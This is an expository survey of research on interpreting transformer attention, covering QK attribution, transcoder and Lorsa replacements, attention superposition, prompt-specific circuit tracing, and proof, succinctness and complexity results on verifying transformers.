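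The head's matrices show how this happens. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They compared the resulting queries and keys using cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |
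| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country and its cities are somewhat similar. The query and key matrices reverse this relation, which lowers the scores of cities that belong to the country and leaves foreign cities almost unaffected. Because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, lowering some scores raises the weight on the other cities. If four French cities each have a score of −2 and Lisbon has a score of 0, then among these five cities Lisbon gets 65% of the attention and each French city about 9%. The head therefore doesn't need a separate mechanism for detecting foreign cities.

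This rule worked much less well on natural text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved several places from the same region with no odd one out. In one passage, 0.87 of the head's attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Of the feature pairs that produced the attention score, the strongest was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other place names. If the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, Zambian names should attend much less to "a".

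| Place in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the rule, and most other countries attended to "a" more than Zambia did. But the median of 0.27 is much closer to Zambia's value than to Ivory Coast's, so being a different country can't by itself explain Ivory Coast's strong attention. The researchers think the rule describes only part of what the head does with places.

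A feature for Zambia was present at the word "a" because an earlier head had attended from "a" back to "Chikumbuso" and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", where the later head's keys picked them up. An attention map of the later head shows a line from "Ivory" to "a" but nothing about Zambia.

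## Whether attention scores can be traced to features

Luger and colleagues found the Zambian feature behind the attention from "Ivory" to "a" by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues developed this technique, QK attribution, in July 2025 to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one text contribute to each other and to the model's output.

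### Why early graphs froze attention

Each edge in an attribution graph measures one feature's contribution to a later one. These contributions add up only if the steps between features are linear, but a transformer's MLP layers, normalisation and attention patterns all involve nonlinear steps. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with transcoders and held normalisation and the attention patterns at their values for the text in question. A head with a frozen attention weight of 0.8 multiplies whatever its OV circuit copies by 0.8, which is linear. Some researchers still use this approach; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) disconnects the QK circuits from its graphs and keeps the OV circuits.

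A graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show which heads carried the information or why they attended where they did. In a multiple-choice question with the answer B, the graph has an edge from the letter B in the list of options to the prediction "B". But the main step in answering is selecting that letter instead of A or C, and the graph doesn't explain that step.

### Multiplying out a score

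A sparse autoencoder rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of features. Kamath and colleagues trained one for every layer, so they could write the vector at the query position as

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q.

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its activation, b is a constant that the autoencoder always adds, and e_q is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The key position has its own activations c_j and its own error e_k. The attention score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, and multiplying out the two sums gives

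score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms that contain b or an error.

Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position.

Suppose a model has a "title" feature with direction (1, 0), which is active on words such as "Aunt", and a "name" feature with direction (0, 1). The rows of the head's W_QK are (0, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). At the query position, "Aunt", the title feature has activation 2 and the name feature has activation 1. At the key position, "Sally", their activations are 1 and 2, respectively. Without constants or errors, the score has four terms.

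| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Activations | Link through W_QK | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Title | 2 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Title | Name | 2 × 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Name | Title | 1 × 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name | Name | 1 × 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 3.5, the same score W_QK gives for the full vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). This head attends to "Sally" mainly because it links titles to names.

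If 100 features are active at each position, an attention score splits into 10,000 terms for pairs of features and 404 terms that involve a constant or an error. That is far fewer than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ products that path expansion gives for a score in GPT-2's last layer. A researcher can sort the terms by size and read only the largest.

The links in the table don't change with the text, so together they form a fixed description of the head, but one far longer than the head's weights. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which allows 100 trillion pairs for each head. QK attribution is practical because few features are active at a time, but it doesn't provide the short summary that analytic traceability requires.

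Tracing a score to features also explains only the score, not the attention weight. The softmax would roughly halve the weight on "Sally" if another position scored as highly. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the positions where a low score mattered.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores in a graph, researchers must know which heads carried each edge. This is hard when an edge connects features several layers apart, because the number of routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance.

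Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by placing features in the residual stream at every layer. An edge then spans one layer and can pass through only one head at a time. Each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading, is

activation of the earlier feature × activation of the later feature × link through the OV circuit × attention weight.

If the product of the two activations is 2, a head with an OV link of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8, while a head with an OV link of 3 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.6. Comparing the heads by attention weight alone would understate the second head's role.

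Because this solution no longer uses transcoders, the graph's edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the text being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives that place features in the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs.

### Repeating a name

Kamath and colleagues returned to the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

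QK attribution recovered two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to "Aunt" because features for first names at the query position match features for titles at the key position. These heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

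This has the same structure as the 2021 account of induction heads, but the heads match categories as well as exact tokens. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, both kinds of match contribute to the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue": features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and features for relatives' names match each other. The two hardly interact, so this part of the score has a rank of at least 2.

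To test the account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The features therefore affect where the model attends, at least on this prompt.

The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others, which supports this explanation. If they are right, even a perfect explanation of the heads active on a text won't be enough to predict what happens when one of them changes, because the heads that take over may have done nothing on the original text.

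The same method helped explain how Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" with "grand". A few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and their attention scores depend on a query feature for opposites. Suppressing that feature made the model predict "petit" and its synonyms.

### Choosing an answer

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). Haiku answers B. Kamath and colleagues traced this choice to a "correct answer" feature at the key position. The constant term on the query side makes the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers by default, and a query feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. When the researchers removed the "correct answer" feature from option B and added it to A or C, the model's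 answer changed accordingly.

This explains how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it marks the option. The feature that marks it seems to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues couldn't follow the connection from the question to the option because error terms hid it.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, challenges this account as a general explanation. It tests Llama 3 models on prompts with the question first and prompts with the options first. When the options come first, a model that reads from left to right can't mark one as correct while reading it, because it hasn't reached the question. Any success on such prompts needs another mechanism. The post acknowledges that models may still use the feature in particular cases or to support other mechanisms. Its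 analysis covers only heads with a large direct effect on the output, and could have missed a "correct answer" circuit that works indirectly or uses the same heads. The objection therefore limits how far the explanation generalises but doesn't overturn the experiment on Haiku.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found two groups of heads that compare the colour in the question with the banana directly. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear sign of this.

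The combination of a yellow feature at the query position and banana features at the key position raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads. A red feature has the opposite effect in both groups. When concordance heads attend to "banana", they write a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". Discordance heads write a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

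The researchers then suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer. However, changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different property, while one discordance head can be enough to reject a statement.

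The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the feature for "5". As with the banana example, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first works out the answer.

The heads' weights support this account without relying on the autoencoders. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as one would expect if the first group responds to matches and the second to mismatches. None of the other case studies has such a check. Even with this check, Kamath and colleagues don't know which kinds of property the heads can compare, and their names for the heads describe only the roles the heads play on the prompt they studied.

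### Units smaller than a head

QK attribution keeps the original heads, even though one head may do several jobs. Other researchers have tried to divide an attention layer into units that each do one job.

The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the attention layer's output. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that the autoencoder's features were broadly interpretable. Adding them to attribution graphs helped less than the researchers had hoped, because they could often guess the new features from the old graph. The autoencoder also can't explain the attention patterns, because its input comes after the heads have combined information from different positions.

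Jermyn and colleagues preferred a multi-token transcoder, which works in three steps.

1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every position.
2. Each feature moves to other positions along its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at a position into an output vector.

For example, suppose a feature has activation 3 at "Sally" and mixes two heads in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3. If these heads put attention weights of 0.9 and 0.4 on "Sally", the feature's activation at the attending token is 3 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 2.25.

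The researchers trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks positive or negative sentiment and changes sign when the text reverses the sentiment. Such a feature shows what information moves and between which positions, but it uses the heads' attention patterns without explaining them.

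In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns new attention patterns by replacing each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the original 32, with 128 active per token.

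Some of the small heads divide up a task in a way people can follow. When Llama reads "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In an automated comparison on Pythia, Lorsa's small heads were about as interpretable as the features of attention-output autoencoders, with six wins, three losses and 15 ties.

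Lorsa simplifies the OV circuit much more than the QK circuit. Using fewer query and key dimensions reduced its accuracy, so Lorsa keeps the original number and groups of small heads share a QK circuit. The 6,000 small heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 QK circuits, so about 64 heads share each attention pattern. The Lorsa replacement also has eight times as many parameters as the original layer, and most of its heads are inactive.

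Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from rank-1 pairs of query and key features. They could not match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added. They suspect that rank-1 pairs may be unsuitable. Together with Lorsa's loss of accuracy, this result supports the argument that attention needs units of higher rank, though poor training could also explain both results.

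Researchers have since combined Lorsa with QK attribution. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which transcoders replace the MLP layers and Lorsa replaces the attention layers. For each attention unit, the graph lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. These graphs help explain why each unit attends where it does, which the frozen graphs omitted, but they describe a replacement model and not the original heads. Luger and colleagues point out another drawback, that a single behaviour such as copying may be split across many units because each writes only one direction.

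### Whether heads share their jobs

The case for dividing up heads is stronger if one behaviour can be spread over several heads, a phenomenon researchers call attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by restricting each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

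Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate autoencoders for the two layers. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. They called their overall evidence for attention superposition significant but asked readers to treat their results as preliminary.

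Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in May 2026, although Jermyn is an author of both papers. The statements are compatible because Luger and colleagues ask for stricter evidence. They require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear from several heads together. They exclude a known group of heads that jointly determine where to break a line, because each of those heads makes sense by itself.

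The experiment with restricted features can't distinguish these cases. If two induction heads do similar work, a feature restricted to one of them loses the other's contribution, even though both heads are easy to interpret. The Lorsa paper's count of units spread over several heads may have the same weakness. One Lorsa unit that predicts a repeated "you" is divided almost equally between two induction heads in Pythia-160M.

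Toy models do contain clearer cases. In *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, two heads share a task by ranking the same tokens in opposite orders, so together they don't miss important information. Luger and colleagues doubt that existing toy models capture what happens in real heads. The evidence shows that heads in language models often share work, but not yet that they contain behaviours that can't be seen in any single head.

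### Three methods that need no replacement

Three methods from 2026 trace attention in the original model without training autoencoders or transcoders. One starts from features that a researcher chooses, another from the directions in each head's QK matrix, and the third from the model's output.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that don't, with everything else the same. For each group, they make a table of the average product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, then subtract one table from the other.

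Suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates, both either 1 or −1, and the first encodes whether a word is a fruit. We can make a table with a cell for each pairing of a query coordinate with a key coordinate. Each cell holds the average product of the two coordinates when the query and key match on fruit, minus the average when they don't. The first coordinates multiply to 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so their cell is 2. The other average products are the same in both groups, so the other cells are 0. This shows that the head uses one direction to compare fruit. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of this table finds the directions.

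Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small trained heads that had to match two known features. It recovered the correct number of directions when the head had enough dimensions for both features, but failed when the head compressed them into fewer. They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including heads that pick out all the items of one category from a list. In those heads, five categories such as fruit and animals each took up a single direction.

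They also studied prompts that list objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds a particular object. Some heads find the box partly by the object's place in the list, which usually takes two or three directions, and partly by the object's identity, which usually takes nine or ten. Swapping both components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. Some attention tasks therefore seem to need more than the two to six dimensions that Luger and colleagues consider manageable, but far fewer than the 128 in a Llama head.

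In both tasks, the chosen features left part of the attention unexplained. Researchers also have to know which features to look for, so they can use the method to confirm an idea about what a head does, but not to discover a function nobody has thought of.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement with a method called ACC++. The method uses singular value decomposition to split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. It treats what each earlier component writes in each direction as a separate signal. For a head in GPT-2's last layer, 144 earlier components and 64 directions give 9,216 possible signals for a query. ACC++ ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

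Because ACC++ recalculates the softmax after each removal, it accounts for competition between positions, unlike QK attribution. It also produces much smaller graphs than its 2025 predecessor, ACC, which approximated the softmax linearly. The table compares the two methods on sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct next word is "Kelly".

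| Model | Average edges with ACC | Average edges with ACC++ | Signals that passed the interpretability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A signal passed the interpretability test if a language model judged that a short description fit the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. This test is lenient, and the share of signals that passed was smallest in the largest model.

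The graphs also changed with the wording. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, GPT-2 marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head attends to it because of that mark. If the sentence repeats the second name instead of the first, the same head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Pythia's graphs depended more on the surface wording than on the order of the names. An accurate graph for one sentence may therefore not describe the mechanism the model uses on a very similar one. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLP layers, so it can't show how they produced the signals they send to attention heads.

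*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces a predicted word back to the input words through both attention and MLP layers, using a method called UNPACK. The method starts with each component's contribution to the predicted word and passes this credit backward. At an attention head, the credit goes to earlier positions and then to the components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values. At an MLP layer, it goes to the neurons and then to the components that activated them.

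On 100 sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, the best version of UNPACK gave the correct name the most credit 97% of the time for GPT-2 small. Versions that followed only the keys did so at most 21% of the time. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best version's rate was 76% for the smallest and 100% for the other four. UNPACK also recovered all three connections between types of heads that earlier researchers had found by intervening on GPT-2.

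These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that follows copying will tend to credit the correct name, which is where the model copies its answer from. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked the repeated name, "Jack" in the example. In every model they tested, its second mention received less credit than its first, as the known mechanism predicts. But they had to look separately at queries, keys or values to recover the known connections, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know which to examine. UNPACK also assumes that queries, keys and values share the credit equally, and it discards small contributions to keep the number of paths manageable. Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a task whose mechanism is unknown.

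## What proofs and complexity results say about transformers

The tracing methods described so far explain attention on one text at a time, and slightly rewording the text can change the mechanism they find. Proofs and complexity theorems cover every possible input, so they could in principle turn "inherently harder to interpret" into a claim that someone can prove or refute. That claim might concern the length of proofs about a network, the length of equivalent descriptions in another form, or the computation needed to answer questions about its behaviour.

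### Shortening a proof with the QK and OV circuits

Gross and colleagues start from the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Their models output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 and have one attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 parameters. The structure of their short proofs shows which parts of the head are easy to summarise.

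The head's attention score hardly depends on the number at the last position, where the model gives its answer, but it rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the attended number. After the softmax, 41 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The OV circuit copies the attended number, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Because the head's output is a weighted average, a proof can check simplified versions of the sequences instead of all 64⁴, about 16.8 million. For the sequence 20, 50, 30, 10, the simplified versions end in 10 and otherwise contain 50 and at most one of 20 and 30, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 or 30, 50, 30, 10. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model answers 50 for all of these, it must answer 50 for the original sequence too. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of the largest number, the last number and one more, of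 which there are at most 64³ = 262,144. The guarantee drops to 95% because the proof counts a sequence as wrong if the model fails on any of its simplified versions.

Still shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations by assuming the worst about each part of the calculation separately, which can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose the model's safety margin is f + g. If f is 0 and g is 10 for one input, and f is 10 and g is 0 for another, the margin is 10 both times, but adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives 0. Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the smallest values. A short proof guarantees 70% with this trick and 35% without it.

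The QK circuit was easier to simplify than the OV circuit. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so it is nearly a rank-1 matrix that measures the size of a number. A proof that uses this approximation still guarantees 67.5% accuracy. The researchers found no similar shortcut for the OV circuit, which copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, so they had to multiply its matrices out in full. They suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the circuit fits so many numbers into so few dimensions.

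In this model, the content-dependent weights were easy to compress and the fixed copying step was not. The tensor-lifting argument would predict the reverse, but this result may not carry over to language models, where most directions of the QK matrices typically have to be kept.

### Why small errors add up

A product of four matrices determines the QK scores in these models: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Replacing this product with a rank-1 matrix causes only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with a rank-1 approximation would make the proof shorter, but the resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer gives a useful guarantee.

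A proof must allow for errors combining in the worst possible way. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1, with random signs, typically add up to about 10 because most of them cancel, but if the signs are unknown, a proof must allow for a total of 100. In a deep network, later layers can then magnify that total.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, a trained network could behave very regularly without there being a short proof that it does. This would be a serious obstacle to analytic traceability, but it isn't specific to attention, because any network that passes approximate results through several matrices would face it.

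### Proofs for networks without attention

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later tried the same approach on MLP layers in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. These models always give each number an attention weight of one half, so an MLP layer with 512 neurons performs all the nonlinear computation.

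Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes roughly the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The layer adds up these areas to approximate an integral whose exact value is highest for the correct answer. This let the researchers prove an upper bound on the layer's error over all 3,481 inputs without running it on each one. The actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's size, but the proofs could only show that it was below 48% to 70%. Yip and colleagues consider nonlinear steps like this one the main obstacle to shorter descriptions of small transformers.

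In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks without attention, each with a single layer of ReLU neurons, to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof, based on an explanation of how the networks work, took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no useful guarantee for about half. Many of the networks where it failed didn't work as the explanation described. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network had survived experiments that altered the network's internal values, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not turn it into a useful guarantee for any of the 100.

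Recurrent networks can also be hard to explain, even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models from the Alignment Research Center. One of them, a recurrent network with 432 parameters and no attention, reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, but most of the others were too densely connected to explain. The largest model they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

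The attention model with 8,320 parameters has a 95% guarantee and the attention-free model with 432 parameters has none, but this does not show that attention is easier to interpret. Finding the second-largest number is harder than finding the largest, and ARC uses a different standard. It wants an estimate of the model's accuracy at least as close as one could get by testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. A 95% guarantee for a model that is right 99.9% of the time would not meet that standard. Still, these studies are evidence against the idea that networks become easy to describe once attention is removed.

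None of these proofs comes close to covering a language model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automatic solver to check a small circuit that closes quotation marks in a network the size of GPT-2. To make this possible, Somani removed the normalisation steps and replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program. The results hold for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

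### How much a short transformer can describe

Another way to make "harder" precise is to compare how long descriptions of the same behaviour are in different forms. Theorists simplify the question by having the network answer yes or no to each text. The texts that get a yes make up the network's language. Theorists can then compare the size of the smallest transformer that recognises a language with that of the smallest recurrent network or finite-state automaton that does.

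*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for certain languages, recurrent networks must be exponentially larger than transformers, and automata must be doubly exponentially larger. The result for recurrent networks assumes that they store numbers with fixed precision, and it extends to state-space models.

The proof builds transformers that check whether a text lists all n-digit binary numbers in order. For four digits, such a text might begin 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continue up to 1111. At every #, an attention head finds the previous # and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but a text that passes the check must contain 2ⁿ numbers.

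The same trick works at a second level, where each run of 2ⁿ blocks is one row of a grid. Because the blocks are numbered, an attention head can find the block with the same number in the row above. The network can therefore check that each row follows correctly from the previous one, and in particular that the rows count up from 0 in binary, using 2ⁿ digits. Counting through all these numbers takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ rows.

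If an automaton accepts any text, it accepts one with no more symbols than the automaton has states, because a longer text would take it through some state twice and the loop could be skipped. It therefore needs about as many states as there are symbols in the shortest text it should accept. For n = 30, the number of states has about 323 million digits. A recurrent network whose state holds b bits has at most 2ᵇ different states, so it needs a state of more than a billion bits.

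However, attention doesn't always give the shorter description. A two-state automaton can check whether a string of a's has even length, but no transformer of the kind Bergsträßer and colleagues study, however large, can do this for every length.

The theorems use unique-hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties. Real transformers use softmax, but *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) partly justifies the simplification. When a computer rounds numbers to a fixed precision, softmax on long enough texts becomes an equal average over the highest-scoring positions. Averaging several positions still differs from choosing one, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax transformers are.

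Some evidence suggests that the gap is smaller for them. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that use fixed precision throughout, including inside the attention calculation. If such a transformer accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, which rules out the second level of counting.

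These results don't show that succinct transformers are hard to understand. Analytic traceability requires a description shorter than the weights. An exponentially larger automaton or recurrent network doesn't meet that requirement, but another description might. For example, no one could write down an automaton for the counting transformer with n = 30, but one sentence can describe the transformer's task, which is to check that a text counts correctly up to a certain number.

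### The cost of checking every input

Succinctness makes verification computationally hard. One of the simplest questions about a yes-or-no network is whether it accepts any text at all. If "yes" stands for a dangerous output, a safety check would need to answer this question. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention, meaning that in the worst case an algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

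The corresponding problem is easier for a recurrent network with fixed precision. A search for a text that the network accepts can proceed one token at a time and store little more than the current state, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the network's size. The search may still take exponential time because there can be so many states. If each of the 24,576 numbers in one layer of the smallest Mamba's state takes 16 bits, that layer has up to 2³⁹³²¹⁶ possible states.

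This is the closest these results come to a theorem that attention is inherently harder to interpret, but it compares networks of equal size. A recurrent network that does the same counting as the transformer is exponentially larger, so checking it takes memory that is polynomial in its own size but still exponential in the transformer's.

Other idealisations lead to an even stronger result, undecidability, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every network. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformers with only two attention layers, even when every position gives equal weight to all the others. The proof relies on the fact that averaging with equal weights is enough to perform multiplication.

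1. Suppose a text of ten tokens contains three x's and two y's. Averaging over the text gives every position the shares 0.3 and 0.2.
2. A ReLU step keeps the 0.2 at the three positions that contain an x and writes zero everywhere else.
3. Averaging again gives 3 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.06, which is 0.3 × 0.2.

A network that multiplies and adds can test whether the numbers of x's and y's in a text solve a polynomial equation. For example, three x's and two y's solve x² = 2y² + 1. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it accepts at least one text.

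The attention weights in this construction don't depend on the input, and the attention patterns have the shortest possible description. The difficulty comes from combining a fixed average with nonlinear steps at each position. Worst-case hardness can therefore also arise in networks that mix positions in a fixed way.

The result also depends on numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Yang and colleagues found a similar boundary for transformers that attend only to earlier positions.

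| Idealised transformer | Can an algorithm always tell whether it accepts any text? |
|---|---|
| Equal attention weights, precision grows with the text, two attention layers | No |
| Fixed precision outside attention, growing precision inside it, two layers | No |
| Unique-hard attention | Yes, but the memory needed can be exponential |
| Fixed precision throughout | Yes, and the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long |

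*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) found the same pattern for transformers that read in both directions. The problem is undecidable in general, and decidable but still very hard with fixed precision. Real computers use fixed precision, so the undecidability results don't apply to any model in use. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also works with fixed precision, because it considers the second class in the table too broad for useful guarantees about long texts.

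In practice, verification tools are much more advanced for networks without attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that an annual competition compares tools for feed-forward networks, whereas transformers are still largely beyond what verification tools can handle. Some of that gap may exist because researchers have done little work on verifying transformers, since *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the subject as treated only sparingly.

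### The cost of explaining one decision

Complexity theory can also measure how hard it is to explain a single output. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions on income, debt and savings. For an applicant who meets all three, the values for income and debt are a sufficient reason, because the model would approve the loan whatever the savings were.

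*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that a sufficient reason can be found quickly for linear classifiers and decision trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the smallest one is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still, Σ₂ᵖ-hard, for neural networks. The extra difficulty comes from having to search through sets of inputs and, for each set, through every combination of values for the remaining inputs. With 100 inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

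*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks kinds of model by how hard such questions are to answer. Under standard assumptions, the questions are strictly harder for MLPs than for a class of decision diagrams, and the comparison with perceptrons supports the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. The standard complexity classes don't distinguish shallow MLPs from deep ones.

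None of the models in that ranking contains attention, but we can work out what attention would add for texts of a fixed length. Finding a smallest sufficient reason means asking whether some small set of inputs guarantees the decision, however the rest are filled in. For any network that runs in polynomial time, this problem is no harder than the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, and it is already that hard for MLPs. By this measure, attention can't make a network's decisions harder to explain than an MLP's. The measure is too coarse to show smaller differences, such as one problem taking a thousand times longer than another.

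### From worst cases to trained networks

All of these complexity results concern the hardest networks of a given kind. There is little reason to think training produces such networks, and unless it does, the results don't support the view that attention is opaque.

The counting transformers behind the succinctness theorem show that the worst cases can depend on texts far longer than a model like GPT-2 can process. Even for n = 4, the shortest text that such a network accepts has at least 65,536 symbols, which is 64 times GPT-2's limit. The network rejects every text within that limit, so its behaviour on those texts is very easy to describe.

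A transformer's ability to represent a rule is also a poor guide to whether it will learn that rule. Sälzer and colleagues note that transformers readily learn to tell whether a text contains more a's than b's, but not whether it contains an even number of a's, although some transformer designs can represent both. They also trained transformers that learned rules involving powers of counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. These rules use the same kind of nonlinear counting as the undecidability proof, but each fits in one line, so a network can use that kind of counting and still do something simple.

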